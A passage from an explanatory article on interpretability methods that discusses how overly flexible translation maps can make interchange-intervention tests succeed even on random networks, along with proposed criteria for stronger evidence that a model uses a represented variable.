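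The argument depends on how much the translation can compute. If a layer gives every input a different activation, the activation identifies the input, even if the network has done nothing useful with it. A powerful enough translation can recover the input from the activation, compute the program's variables itself and put each on its own axis. After a swap, it can translate back into any activation that makes the rest of the network give the program's answer, as long as one exists. The test then succeeds for every swap because the translation does the computing.

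They confirmed that this can happen in practice. When they used a non-linear translation, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the same name-completion task, which an untrained model can't do at all.

One reply is to restrict the translation to rotations or other linear maps. That prevents most of the cheating, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. It would also rule out some genuine curved variables. A looser restriction would need a reason for allowing some nonlinear maps but not others, hence the dilemma of the title.

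Wurgaft and colleagues suggest using positions along shapes fitted to natural activations. The fit doesn't depend on whether swaps succeed, so it can't adjust the shape to produce the right answers. This helps, but the method still needs a control, because a random network can also turn a smoothly varying input into a smooth curve, and the researcher's labels help determine which curve to fit.

The other reply is to demand that the translation generalise. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that questions about what a network computes are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. New examples of the same kind may be too easy a test for a very flexible translation. The number circles in Llama passed a harder one, in which Feucht and colleagues fitted the circles only to plain sums, then used them to steer answers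 about months, weekdays and hours. We would not expect this to work if the translation had only memorised how to produce the right sums.

### What would count as strong evidence of use

No single experiment rules out all these problems, so the best evidence would combine several tests on the same shape:

1. Swapping positions on the shape changes the output as the proposed variable predicts, including for values and tasks that played no part in finding the shape.
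2. The altered activations resemble natural ones, and the effect doesn't depend on combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally silent.
3. Moving along the shape works better than an equally large movement off it. For a continuous concept, this should hold at values between those used to fit the shape.
4. Researchers can identify the components that read the shape, explain what operation they perform, and disrupt the behaviour by disabling them.
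5. The same procedure fails on a network with random weights and with shuffled labels.

The fourth test best distinguishes a shape from a lookup table. A table would give the right output for each stored value without needing neurons that add angles. The test is also the hardest to apply, because it requires tracing a computation through the model's weights. For a behaviour such as sycophancy, researchers don't yet know which operation to look for.
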